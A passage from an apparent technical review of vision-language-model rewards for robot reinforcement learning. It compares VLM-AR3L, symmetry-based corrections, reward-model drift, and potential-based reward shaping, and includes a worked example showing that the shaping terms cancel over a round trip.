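Two other recent methods improve the reward during training but are not compared with FuRL because FuRL needs the sparse reward. *VLM-AR3L* trains its reward networks on Gemini's choices between pairs of frames. Its agents always succeeded on the three Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer, while FuRL's agents opened the drawer in 80% of cases with a fixed goal. These numbers are not directly comparable because *VLM-AR3L* again used the best version of each agent.

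Koussios and colleagues' method, which relies on regularities such as mirror symmetry, also slightly reduced the EPIC distance in two robot tasks, from 0.344 to 0.313 for reaching a position and from 0.296 to 0.261 for turning a cube in a robot hand. They argue that VLM rewards often fail because they violate such regularities, not because the model misunderstands the scene. However, their evidence for this is limited because they initially trained on the true reward.

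Changing the reward during training can create new problems. In *VLM-AR3L*, the network that scores single frames gave the same expert demonstration very different scores after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. The network that compares frames was more consistent. Luo and colleagues point out that if an agent learns from stored experience, its old rewards also need to be recalculated after each update to the reward model, or it will learn from outdated scores.

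Researchers can also limit the harm from errors without correcting them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) trains a score $\Phi$ on a VLM's preferences and adds only its change to the sparse reward:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the score is 0.2 in the starting position and 0.6 next to a closed door. Ignoring discounting, the arm earns 0.4 for moving to the door, nothing for staying there and −0.4 for moving back. The extra rewards cancel over a round trip, so mistakes in the score do not change which policy is best.

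Agents learned faster with this method than with the sparse reward alone in all the Meta-World tasks tested. When the researchers added the VLM-based score directly, errors in that score led some agents to settle on worse behavior. The method helped less reliably in a simulated kitchen. Even if the best policy stays the same, a misleading score can send the agent in the wrong direction before its first success.
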